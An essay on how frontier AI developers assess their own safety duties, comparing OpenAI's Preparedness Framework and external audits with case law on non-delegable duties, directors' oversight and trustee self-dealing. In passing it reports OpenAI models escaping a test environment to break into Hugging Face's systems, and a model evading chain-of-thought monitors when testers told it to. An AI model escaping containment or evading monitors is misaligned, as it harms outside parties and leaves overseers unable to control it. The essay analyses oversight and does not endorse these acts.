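# Assessing One's Own Safety Duties: Delegation, Self-Certification and Conflicts of Interest in AI Developers

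## What it means to assess one's own safety duty

In safety self-assessment, an organisation that must keep something safe also judges whether it has succeeded. Manufacturers do this when they test their own products before sale. Companies that develop frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning general-purpose models at or near the best in the world, also mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The practice raises legal questions about who may judge and who is liable for a wrong judgment, and a factual question about how accurate the judgments are.

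OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a clear case. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

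OpenAI's own staff carry out almost every step that follows. They run automated tests and compare the scores with levels set in advance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the available evidence, not only the scores, and may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper research. If safeguards are necessary, staff describe them in a second report, and the group recommends for or against deployment. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable ones are available.

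In September 2026 OpenAI applied this policy to a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Path to Astra* also finds that the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, which OpenAI began two days later. The policy had slowed OpenAI's work, as the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened protections. In August it had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

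### Duty-holders and assessors

A *duty-holder* is a person or organisation obliged by law, a contract or its own public commitment to keep something safe. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is a duty-holder by public commitment only. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, points out that the framework is voluntary, but adds that the European Union's AI Act obliges frontier developers to adopt such a policy. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the European rules and with California's law on frontier AI.

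An *assessor* is whoever judges whether the duty-holder has met the duty. If the duty-holder or people under its direction make that judgment, it is a *self-assessment*. The Safety Advisory Group is an *internal unit*, meaning a group whose members the leadership appoints and can overrule. Its verdict is therefore a self-assessment, however sceptical its members are.

*Self-certification* is a narrower term for a formal declaration by the duty-holder to which a statute or regulator gives legal effect. For instance, a manufacturer may be allowed to sell a product once it signs a statement that the product meets a requirement. OpenAI's finding on Astra was a self-assessment under the company's own policy, not a self-certification.

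A *third-party assessor* is organisationally separate from the duty-holder, regardless of who chooses or pays it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, still counts as a third party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the strongest current case for such assessors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They use "assessment" for any activity that measures the properties of a system or company, confirms a specific claim about it, or does both. An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence. For frontier AI, they want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information.

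Brundage and colleagues' proposals suggest that auditors can have conflicts of interest even when they are separate from the company they audit, although at one point they treat third parties as free of such conflicts. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

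The claim about the developers themselves is harder to dispute. A company that competes on capability and speed, and also decides when its own system is too risky to release, has a *structural conflict of interest*, meaning one that arises from its roles, whether or not anyone acts in bad faith. Lawyers use a related term, *dual capacity*, for one body that holds two roles whose interests can conflict.

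### The documents, and who reads them

The Preparedness Framework is a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy stating which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards follow. The developer writes the policy and can amend it. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, such policies commonly include plans for internal and external oversight and a procedure for updates.

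A *system card* is a document about one model that the developer publishes around the launch. It describes the tests the developer ran, the behaviour and risks it found, and the safeguards it applied. System cards often cite outside findings too, but Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside work that relies on non-public information.

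In a *risk report*, the developer goes further and uses the evidence to argue how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes its own risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on them, with provisions on redaction and external review. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers the company selects.

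How much any of these documents binds its author depends on the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. The study also criticizes many commitments as too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them, a problem that bears directly on self-assessment.

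Vague text favours whoever decides what it means, and here that is the duty-holder. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had omitted safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that its framework requires at that level. Nolan reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards apply only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate unaided for extended periods, which this model had not demonstrated. The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. The critics' reading seems to fit the text better, but under the framework nobody outside the company could rule on the point.

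A similar dispute followed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought so on a plain reading, but conceded that the attack might fall short because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say directly whether the models had reached the threshold, but promised a technical report after a review with external advisers and oversight from its board committee. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

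### Liability, eligibility and evidential weight

Three questions apply to any assessment of a safety duty, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

- **Liability:** who is liable if the assessment is wrong?
- **Eligibility:** who is eligible to make it?
- **Evidential weight:** how much should an outsider believe it?

The answers can differ. If a statute lets a manufacturer certify its own product, the certificate is lawful, but it may do little to reassure a buyer who knows that withholding it would have cost the manufacturer a year's sales.

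Suppose OpenAI had hired an outside laboratory, given it full access to Astra, and received a report that the safeguards were sound. The public would have had better grounds for confidence. But if the safeguards had then failed and someone had suffered harm, the report would not by itself have moved any liability away from OpenAI. Where a duty is non-delegable, the duty-holder may delegate the work but remains liable for a breach. An audit can still matter in court. Brundage and colleagues argue that it could help a business that adopts an AI system show that it took reasonable care. That is a defence against negligence, but it does not transfer liability to the auditor.

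Strong evidence can also come from people with no authority to make an assessment. Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's framework, but the intrusion into its systems was arguably better evidence of what the models could do than a good benchmark score.

The questions do affect one another. A company that expects to pay for a wrong assessment has a reason to look harder for danger, but also a reason not to put bad news in writing. Which reason is stronger will depend on the rules about disclosure.

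### Independence, competence, access and honesty

The weight of a safety assessment as evidence depends on the assessor's independence, competence, access and honesty. Independent assessors have no stake in the result and take no direction from anyone who does. Competence is the skill to carry out the assessment, access is the ability to examine what matters, and honesty is the willingness to report what one found. Debates about self-assessment tend to concentrate on independence, but the other three matter just as much. A retired judge, for example, might be independent and honest but not know how to test a model for hacking ability.

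The duty-holder nearly always has better access than an outside assessor. In its capability tests, for example, OpenAI aims to measure everything that a determined adversary could extract, so its staff use the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. A researcher who uses the public product gets a version that OpenAI has trained to refuse some requests, and may conclude that the model lacks a capability when the refusals are only hiding it.

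The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can complement internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems. It adds that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, agree that third parties often lack the access they need to assess risk. They expect private information to matter more over time, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally and partly because they may withhold details that criminals could exploit.

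The people who know most about a system may not know most about the harm it could do. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in highly specialised or classified areas. Close-knit teams are also prone to groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, so even able, well-informed and sincere insiders can miss a problem.

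A stake in the result does not make an assessor a liar. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on launch day, disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, though this was unwelcome news about a new flagship product. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors inspect, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers instructed it to. Brundage and colleagues worry about quieter pressures, where managers push a safety team to narrow the scope of a test or to sign off early to keep a launch date, and every sentence in the resulting report could still be true.

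### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation makes evidential weight more exact. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe before anyone assesses it. Two assessors each pass 95% of safe models, but the strict one passes 10% of unsafe models and the lenient one passes 60%. If each assessor examined 1,000 such models, 200 unsafe and 800 safe, the results would be as follows.

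| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 | 120 |
| Total passes | 780 | 880 |
| Chance that a model with a pass is unsafe | 20 ÷ 780 ≈ 2.6% | 120 ÷ 880 ≈ 13.6% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the prior chance of danger, *u* is the share of unsafe models that the assessor passes and *s* is the share of safe models that the assessor passes, then the chance of danger after a pass is *pu* ÷ (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*s*). If *u* and *s* are equal, the chance stays at 20% after a pass. The lenient assessor's pass does lower the chance of danger, but leaves it about five times as high as the strict assessor's pass does.

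The duty-holder is not necessarily the more lenient assessor. An outsider with poor access could easily miss 60% of unsafe models, while a conscientious internal team might miss only 10%. Whether insiders or outsiders are more often lenient is an empirical question that can't be decided by definition.

A failing verdict, by contrast, is informative even when the assessor is lenient. The strict assessor fails 180 unsafe models and 40 safe ones, so a fail raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 82%. The lenient assessor fails 80 unsafe models and the same 40 safe ones, so a fail still raises the chance to about 67%. By the same reasoning, outsiders had more cause to accept OpenAI's finding that Astra was dangerous enough to count as Critical, which led to delay and extra safeguards, than its finding that the safeguards were sufficient, which cleared the way for the launch. However, the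 first finding also partly served the company's interest, since a claim of exceptional capability is good advertising.

Outsiders also seldom know an assessor's true pass rates. Someone who thinks an assessor is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance of danger after a pass at about 8.4%. They would apply that figure to any developer that passes its own tests, although the chance is 2.6% if the developer tests strictly and 13.6% if it tests leniently. Brundage and colleagues describe the commercial result as adverse selection, in which careful developers pay more for safety work while less careful ones can make similar claims for less.

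## Court decisions on delegating a safety duty

When an assessor approves something unsafe and it injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays damages. The decision depends heavily on whether the assessor worked for the duty-holder or for someone else.

### Employees and contractors

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) that the employer commits no tort (civil wrong) of its own but is liable for the employee's tort as a matter of public policy.

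A company that assigns an assessment to its own safety team transfers no liability, because the team is part of the company. The team's mistakes are the company's mistakes, even if the company calls the team independent. A board committee's decisions are also the company's, even if its members are not employees.

A hirer is not usually liable for the negligence of independent contractors, who run their own businesses and agree to do a job, because it does not usually control how they work. British judges have extended vicarious liability to relationships that closely resemble employment, while Foster (2026) reads a recent Australian decision, *Bird v DP*, as confining the doctrine mainly and perhaps entirely to actual employees. In both countries, the hirer is still liable for its own carelessness, for instance in choosing an incompetent firm.

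In some cases, a non-delegable duty prevents a duty-holder from avoiding liability for a dangerous job by contracting it out. In *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Montgomery* (2007), the High Court of Australia distinguished an ordinary duty to take reasonable care from a non-delegable duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken. A careful company that hires a seemingly competent contractor meets the ordinary duty, but it breaches a non-delegable duty if the contractor does the work negligently.

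### The employer's duty to its workers

The leading British case concerned a coal mine. Mr English was underground at the end of a day shift when someone started the haulage machinery. It crushed him before he could reach a safety recess. According to isurv's *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English*, mines reportedly stopped the haulage routinely during shift changes, and the men's safety depended on it.

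The company replied that it had left the technical management of the mine to a competent, qualified manager, as the law required. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, an owner without the right qualifications had to appoint someone who held them and stay out of technical management. Mr English could not rely on vicarious liability, because the doctrine of common employment then prevented workers from suing their employer over a fellow employee's negligence. He could therefore win only if the company had broken a duty of its own.

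The House of Lords held in 1937 that an employer could not discharge its safety duty by delegating it to a competent person. The employer owed its workers competent staff, adequate equipment, and a proper system of work with effective supervision. Lord Macmillan accepted that an owner without technical knowledge must act through someone who has it, but said the obligation remained the owner's "no matter how competent the agent". Lord Wright said that if delegation ended the duty, an employer could hire good senior managers, leave everything to them and escape liability however dangerous the result. The injured worker would then be left with a probably worthless claim against a colleague.

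*Wilsons* thus separates eligibility from liability, since the owner was ineligible to do the work but still liable when its manager did it badly. Lord Wright limited the employer's personal duty to the system of work and excluded casual negligence, such as a foreman's isolated failure to use the proper equipment.

The judges may have acted partly to avoid the doctrine of common employment, which Parliament abolished in 1948. But courts continued to apply the duty after that, including to people who were not employees. *McDermid v Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co Ltd* (1987) concerned a deckhand employed by Nash who, according to the Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, was injured on another company's tug. The House of Lords held that an employer must both devise a safe system of work and operate it. An employer that fails to do so cannot defend itself by showing that it delegated the task,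 whether to an employee or to anyone else.

The High Court of Australia had reached the same position three years earlier in *Anastasios Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984). A metal rod fell on a railway worker beneath a crane. His employer had hired the crane from another firm, whose employee was operating it. Justice Mason saw no convincing way to distinguish delegation to an employee from delegation to a contractor. If the duty is personal to the employer, the employer is liable no matter who performs it negligently.

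The English case *Uren v Corporate Leisure* (2011) is especially relevant to self-assessment because the delegated task was itself a risk assessment. An employee of the Ministry of Defence was injured at an event for which a contractor supplied and supervised the equipment, and the ministry argued that the contractor was responsible for assessing the risk. The Court of Appeal held that an employer cannot delegate its duty to assess risk in this way unless it has satisfied itself that the contractor made a thorough assessment. A duty-holder that relies on someone else's report must therefore know enough to judge it.

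### Brakes and swimming lessons

All these claimants were workers suing their employers, but the parties in the California Supreme Court case *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) were strangers. Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she hit Kathleen Maloney's car, which was waiting at a traffic light. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes three months earlier and fitted a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault.

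The court agreed that Rath had not been negligent but still held her liable. It refused to impose strict liability, which applies even when nobody was negligent, because that would need a whole new set of rules for allocating losses between road users. Instead, it held that her statutory duty to maintain the brakes was non-delegable, so the mechanic's negligence was no defence. In a companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), the California Supreme Court said that a driver could escape liability by proving that neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, which strict liability would not allow.

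Chief Justice Traynor placed the loss on the owner for several reasons. She benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with enough money to pay for mistakes, and can demand an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse her. Her insurance can also spread the cost. These are mostly arguments about who can best bear and manage the loss, and they would apply to many companies that release dangerous products. But the court also relied on two more specific rules from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. They cover activities that threaten a grave risk of serious bodily harm unless someone carefully maintains the equipment, and people whom a statute or regulation requires to provide specified safeguards.

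British law is narrower. *Woodland* arose from a school swimming lesson in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury. The teacher and lifeguard worked for a contractor, not for the education authority, and two lower courts had rejected her claim that the authority owed her a non-delegable duty. The UK Supreme Court revived it, and Lord Sumption identified five features that such cases share once claims about public highways and hazardous operations are set aside:

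1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. Before the negligent act, the two already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's custody or care and implied a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty, along with the custody or control that goes with it.
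5. The delegate was negligent in performing that very function, not in some side matter.

Lord Sumption approved two earlier rulings that illustrate what the fourth feature excludes. In the first, an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. In the second, *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a hospital had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory. The hospital was not liable for the laboratory's mistake because it was not treating the patient and she was not in its care. An organisation that commissions a test for somebody outside its care may therefore escape liability for a negligent result if it chose the tester carefully.

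A company's liability can therefore depend heavily on how a statute words its duty. A company required to obtain an outside assessment might only have to arrange one, whereas a company required to keep its product safe is more likely to be liable for whatever the assessor missed.

### The case against non-delegable duties

Some judges think it is a mistake to hold that a safety duty cannot be delegated. In *Chartaprops 16 v Silberman* (2008), a case in South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, Mrs Silberman had slipped on a spillage in a Johannesburg shopping mall. Chartaprops owned the mall and had hired a cleaning company, whose staff were supposed to pass over every part of the floor at least every five minutes. The spillage had been there for at least half an hour. Chartaprops' manager met the cleaning supervisor each morning and inspected the floors daily.

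Four of the five judges held the cleaners liable and the owner not liable. Justice Ponnan, writing for them, complained that nobody had found a coherent test for which duties are non-delegable, and he quoted the scholar Glanville Williams, who called the concept a "logical fraud". He reasoned that almost any contractor's work can endanger someone, so a broad exception would erase the distinction between contractors and employees, and that ordinary negligence law already demands more care where the danger is greater. He also thought the party immediately responsible should bear the cost, because modern contractors are often richer than the people who hire them, and making the hirer liable helps a victim only if the contractor cannot pay.

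Justice Nugent would have reversed both results. He reasoned that a visitor to a mall expects the owner to keep the floor safe, cannot judge the cleaners' competence, and cannot find out which of them was at fault. The owner and the cleaning company can settle between themselves who finally pays. He thought it would be most unjust to make someone who mops floors for a wage legally responsible for the floors' safety, and he saw only a difference of degree when the cleaner was a commercial firm.

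Ponnan's complaint about coherence was fair in 2008, but *Woodland* answers much of it. Lord Sumption shared Ponnan's fear that the exception would displace the rule, which is why the five features are so restrictive. Ponnan's point about ordinary negligence is less persuasive. The disputed cases are those where the hirer met its standard of care and only the contractor fell short, and raising that standard does not help the victim if the hirer still met it. Nugent is more persuasive about evidence, since the owner can find out what its contractor did far more easily than a shopper can. The two judges differ less on cost than they seem to. If the contractor is solvent and has promised an indemnity, it pays in the end under either rule. If it is insolvent, someone innocent must bear the loss, and Nugent would place it on the party that selected the contractor.

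South African courts have since made the defence harder to use. Scott (2023) observes in *Most recent "slip-and-trip" judgment against shop owner* that the courts have not always followed the rule protecting those who hire contractors, particularly in claims by shoppers who fell. In *Cenprop Real Estate (Pty) Ltd v Holtzhauzen* (2022), the companies that owned and managed another mall relied on *Chartaprops* in the Supreme Court of Appeal and lost.

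The supermarket chain Pick 'n Pay made the same argument in *Pick 'n Pay Retailers (Pty) Ltd v Williams and Another* (2026), and the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected it. The store's staff never checked the cleaning contractor's logbook. They relied on a daily walk through the aisles, during which they also looked for expired goods and wrong prices. The judges held that hiring the contractor was not enough and that the store should have supervised it and reviewed the logbook. They quoted Nugent at length without mentioning that he had dissented. The result is still compatible with the majority's view in *Chartaprops*, because the court found the store itself negligent, but a hirer must now check more before it can blame its contractor. The trial court had also ordered the contractor to reimburse Pick 'n Pay for losses the cleaners had negligently caused, much as Nugent had envisaged.

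### What directors may leave to others

The cases so far concern what a company owes to people it injures. Directors also owe fiduciary duties to the company, which means they are legally bound to act in its interest. The most developed law on these duties comes from Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated.

Delaware directors may leave daily management to executives and give most of the board's powers to a committee of directors. The statute reserves a few matters for the full board, such as bylaw changes and merger approvals, but not product safety. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They may rely on outside experts too, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

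A mistaken internal report can protect the directors who relied on it, but not the company. If a safety team negligently tells the board that a product is sound and the product then injures a customer, the company may owe the customer damages while its directors are not liable to anyone. A director who knew the report was wrong would not be protected, because the reliance would not be in good faith.

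Directors must also make some effort to find out what is happening in their company. In *In re Caremark* (1996), shareholders of a healthcare company sued its directors after unlawful payments to doctors cost the company about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement because it thought the claim weak, but said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

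Shareholders must prove bad faith, which means showing that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. This is much harder to prove than carelessness. A foolish decision is not enough, nor is a reporting system that missed the crucial problem. The standard is this high partly because most large Delaware companies have used a statutory option to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. The exemption does not cover bad faith. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, and must also persuade the court that asking the board to bring the claim itself would have been pointless. Any damages go to the company, not to the people its product hurt.

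For two decades, claims that directors had neglected their duty of oversight almost always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it, and that warnings of contamination reached managers but not the board. The company replied that it had to satisfy food regulators and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The court did not consider this a substitute for the board's own system of oversight, because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

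The Court of Chancery followed *Marchand* in the Boeing derivative decision (2021), after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity and litigation problem. The court let the case against the directors continue, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The ruling concerned whether safety information reached the board and did not address whether Boeing should have had an internal unit certifying aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

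Both courts assumed that the complaints were true and asked whether they described bad faith, so neither decision was a verdict. Both complaints described boards with almost no process for overseeing the central danger of their business, a failure that is easy to avoid. A board that creates a safety committee, convenes it regularly and records its discussions has a good defence to the first kind of *Caremark* claim, even if the reports it receives are poor. The doctrine therefore gives directors a strong reason to ask for safety assessments, but a much weaker reason to make sure they are accurate.

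### A wrongly approved test environment

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well a new model can hack. Its internal safety team certifies that the test environment has no route to the internet. But the team missed one, and the model escapes and damages another company's systems, much as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

A developer is vicariously liable for its safety team's negligence under ordinary doctrine, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the team. The victim must still prove that the team owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a loss that the law compensates. The duty of care could be the hardest to prove, because courts are more cautious about purely financial losses than about injury or physical damage. The developer also could not treat the model as a rogue employee, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal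 person and a model is not one. A vicarious liability claim would therefore have to concern the people who built, tested or supervised the model.

If an outside contractor had approved the environment, the victim would have a harder case. The claim would probably fail on the first two *Woodland* features, because a company that merely has computers on the same internet is not in the developer's custody or care. The older English cases on hazardous operations might help, but Lord Sumption called many of their distinctions arbitrary. *Maloney* offers more support, because the developer benefits from the test, chooses the contractor and can insure against the loss, just as the car's owner could. However, the rule on dangerous equipment concerns a grave risk of serious bodily harm, so it fits a disabled hospital better than a stolen database. The rule on statutory safeguards would apply only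 if a statute or regulation prescribed the safeguard, and a voluntary frontier safety framework is neither.

The victim's better argument might be that the developer was itself careless. Even the majority in *Chartaprops* distinguished routine work from work that will cause harm unless someone takes precautions, and trying to elicit hacking from a capable model seems to be the second kind. After *Pick 'n Pay*, a South African court would also ask whether anyone at the developer had examined the contractor's logs or checked the environment independently. A developer that had done neither would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

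Shareholders suing the directors would have to show bad faith. If the board had a safety committee that received regular reports, one mistaken approval would not be enough. A second escape by the same route might be, if the directors knew about the first and deliberately did nothing.

Under established law, AI developers, like other companies, are vicariously liable for negligent staff and must provide their own workers with a safe system of work, and their directors have a duty of oversight. But no court appears to have held that a developer owes the public a non-delegable duty to test its models competently or to contain them during tests. Nor does any court appear to have found an AI developer's directors liable for failed oversight under *Caremark*. When a developer hires an outside assessor, neither it nor the people its models might harm can be sure that the developer remains liable.

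## Court decisions on self-dealing and holding two roles

In the delegation cases, courts mostly decide who pays for a bad assessment. Whether someone with a stake in a decision may make it at all is a separate question, and the oldest law on it concerns trustees, who manage property for another person, the *beneficiary*. Trustees are *self-dealing* when they use their position in a transaction in which they have a personal interest, such as buying the trust's land.

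### The strict rule for trustees

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. Lord Chancellor King found no fraud, but said the trustee should have let the lease run out. According to judy.legal's *Keech v Sanford*, he reasoned that if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal, few landlords would renew a lease for a beneficiary. King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. According to Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, he ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits made since the renewal.

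Lord Eldon gave a more general reason in *Ex parte James* (1803), after a solicitor working on a bankruptcy had bought the bankrupt's estate. He said the courts must undo such purchases "however honest the circumstances", because in most cases "no court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth".

This is an argument about evidence. A trustee who buys from the trust may control the valuation, the timing of the sale and the records. A beneficiary who complains has to show what a disinterested seller would have achieved, but the trustee holds most of the proof. A court that examined each sale on its merits would therefore approve well-hidden dishonest sales along with the honest ones, and Eldon preferred to disallow both.

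The House of Lords applied the same rule to company directors in *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie* (1854). Sir Thomas Blaikie chaired the railway's board when it agreed to buy iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which he was a partner. The railway refused to honour the contract, and the firm sued. Lord Cranworth held that the railway was not bound. He accepted that a conflicted trustee's terms might be as good as anyone else's, or better, but said the rule allowed no inquiry into their fairness.

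The rule applied even though Blaikie was only one of several directors. A lower court judge had doubted whether it should, but Cranworth replied that Blaikie owed his colleagues all his knowledge and skill in getting the lowest price, while his own interest lay in the highest. A single member with a conflict of interest can distort a committee's decision through his advice, even if the others have no stake.

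American lawyers call this the *no-further-inquiry rule*. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) explains that the beneficiary needs to prove only that the trustee dealt with the trust on the trustee's own account. Good faith, a fair price and even a gain to the trust are no defence. The court can make the trustee give up any profit or pay for any loss. Only the beneficiary may cancel the transaction, so a beneficiary who likes the deal can keep it.

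### Exceptions to the strict rule

The rule has always had exceptions. The person who creates a trust (the *settlor*) can authorise a conflict in the trust's terms. Courts also infer permission when a settlor knowingly appoints someone with a conflict, such as a relative who is also a beneficiary. Beneficiaries can consent to a transaction if they know their rights and the material facts. If the trustee has an adverse interest, the transaction's terms must also be fair and reasonable.

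A trustee can also ask a court to approve a transaction in advance. The judge then examines whether it is in the beneficiary's best interest, which is the question the strict rule forbids. Langbein finds this exception especially revealing. An impartial decision-maker reviews the deal, and the beneficiaries get notice and a chance to object. But the process is public, slow and expensive, and a buyer may not wait for it.

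In *Holder v Holder* (1968), the Court of Appeal declined to apply the self-dealing rule because the reasons for it were absent. Victor Holder was an executor of his father's will and a tenant on two of his father's farms. He tried to give up the executorship so that he could buy the farms, but he had already done some minor work as executor, so it was technically too late. He bought the farms at auction and another beneficiary objected. The court let the sale stand because Holder had taken no part in valuing the farms or setting the reserve prices, everyone knew that he wanted to buy, and the price was good. The judges also doubted whether Eldon's pessimism about courts still held, since modern judges investigate people's knowledge and intentions almost daily.

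### Langbein, Leslie and the value of an inquiry

Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, wants to make the exception the general rule. A conflicted transaction would still be presumed invalid, but the trustee could rebut that presumption by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

Langbein mainly argues that Eldon's premise is out of date. In Eldon's time, the Court of Chancery took evidence through written questions that lawyers drafted in advance. Witnesses did not testify at trial, so nobody could cross-examine them. The court had little more than one judge, and people could die before the cases they brought were decided. Langbein calls the strict rule "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about a long-running Chancery suit. Modern courts can order parties to disclose documents and can hear witnesses in person. Trustees must also keep accurate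 accounts, and a professional trustee's records can prove its misconduct.

Langbein also describes cases in which the rule seems to have harmed the people it is meant to protect. In *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955), a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who already farmed the land as her tenant, renewed his own lease for a year because good tenants were hard to find at short notice. The Illinois court accepted that he had acted honestly and that the trust had lost nothing, but gave the trust his profits from the crop. In Langbein's reading, the decision means that the trustee should have left the land idle.

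Other areas of law allow much more serious conflicts. In many American states, a close relative may decide whether to withdraw an incapacitated patient's life support, even though the relative may inherit money that further treatment would use up. Legislators accepted this conflict because the relative is likely to know the patient's wishes best, but they added safeguards. Patients can appoint someone else in advance, an interested person can ask a court to review the decision, and doctors can refuse an instruction that violates accepted medical standards. The law on agents who manage an incapacitated person's property has also become more tolerant of conflicts. JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest* quotes a provision of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act under which an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits.

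Melanie Leslie replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (William & Mary Law Review, 2005). In an article the next year, she distinguished professional trustees from amateurs. According to Boxx's *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries* (2006), Leslie would keep the strict rule for professionals, because beneficiaries struggle to spot a bank's dealings with its own affiliates in the complicated statements it sends them. She would let amateurs plead good faith, because their self-dealing is easier to detect and most of them have never heard of the rule, so it cannot deter them.

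Boxx, also a law professor, doubts that amateur trustees are easier to watch, because families fall out and stop talking, and a well-meaning relative may lack the skill to report properly. She would rather make it easier for beneficiaries to replace a professional trustee. She also thinks the burden of proving a transaction's merits would itself deter a cautious bank. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states, already imposes that burden in some cases. It keeps the strict rule for direct dealings between trustee and trust, but lets a trustee defend a deal with a related party.

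Whether beneficiaries do better under court review than under a ban on self-dealing depends on how many bad transactions the courts catch, as an invented example shows. Suppose trustees propose 100 transactions with themselves, of which 80 would each gain the beneficiaries £1,000 and 20 would each cost them £10,000. A ban produces no gain and no loss. If courts approve every good transaction and catch a share *d* of the bad ones, the beneficiaries' total is 80 × £1,000 − 20 × (1 − *d*) × £10,000, which is positive only if *d* is above 60%. Eldon in effect thought *d* was low, and Langbein thinks better procedure has raised it.

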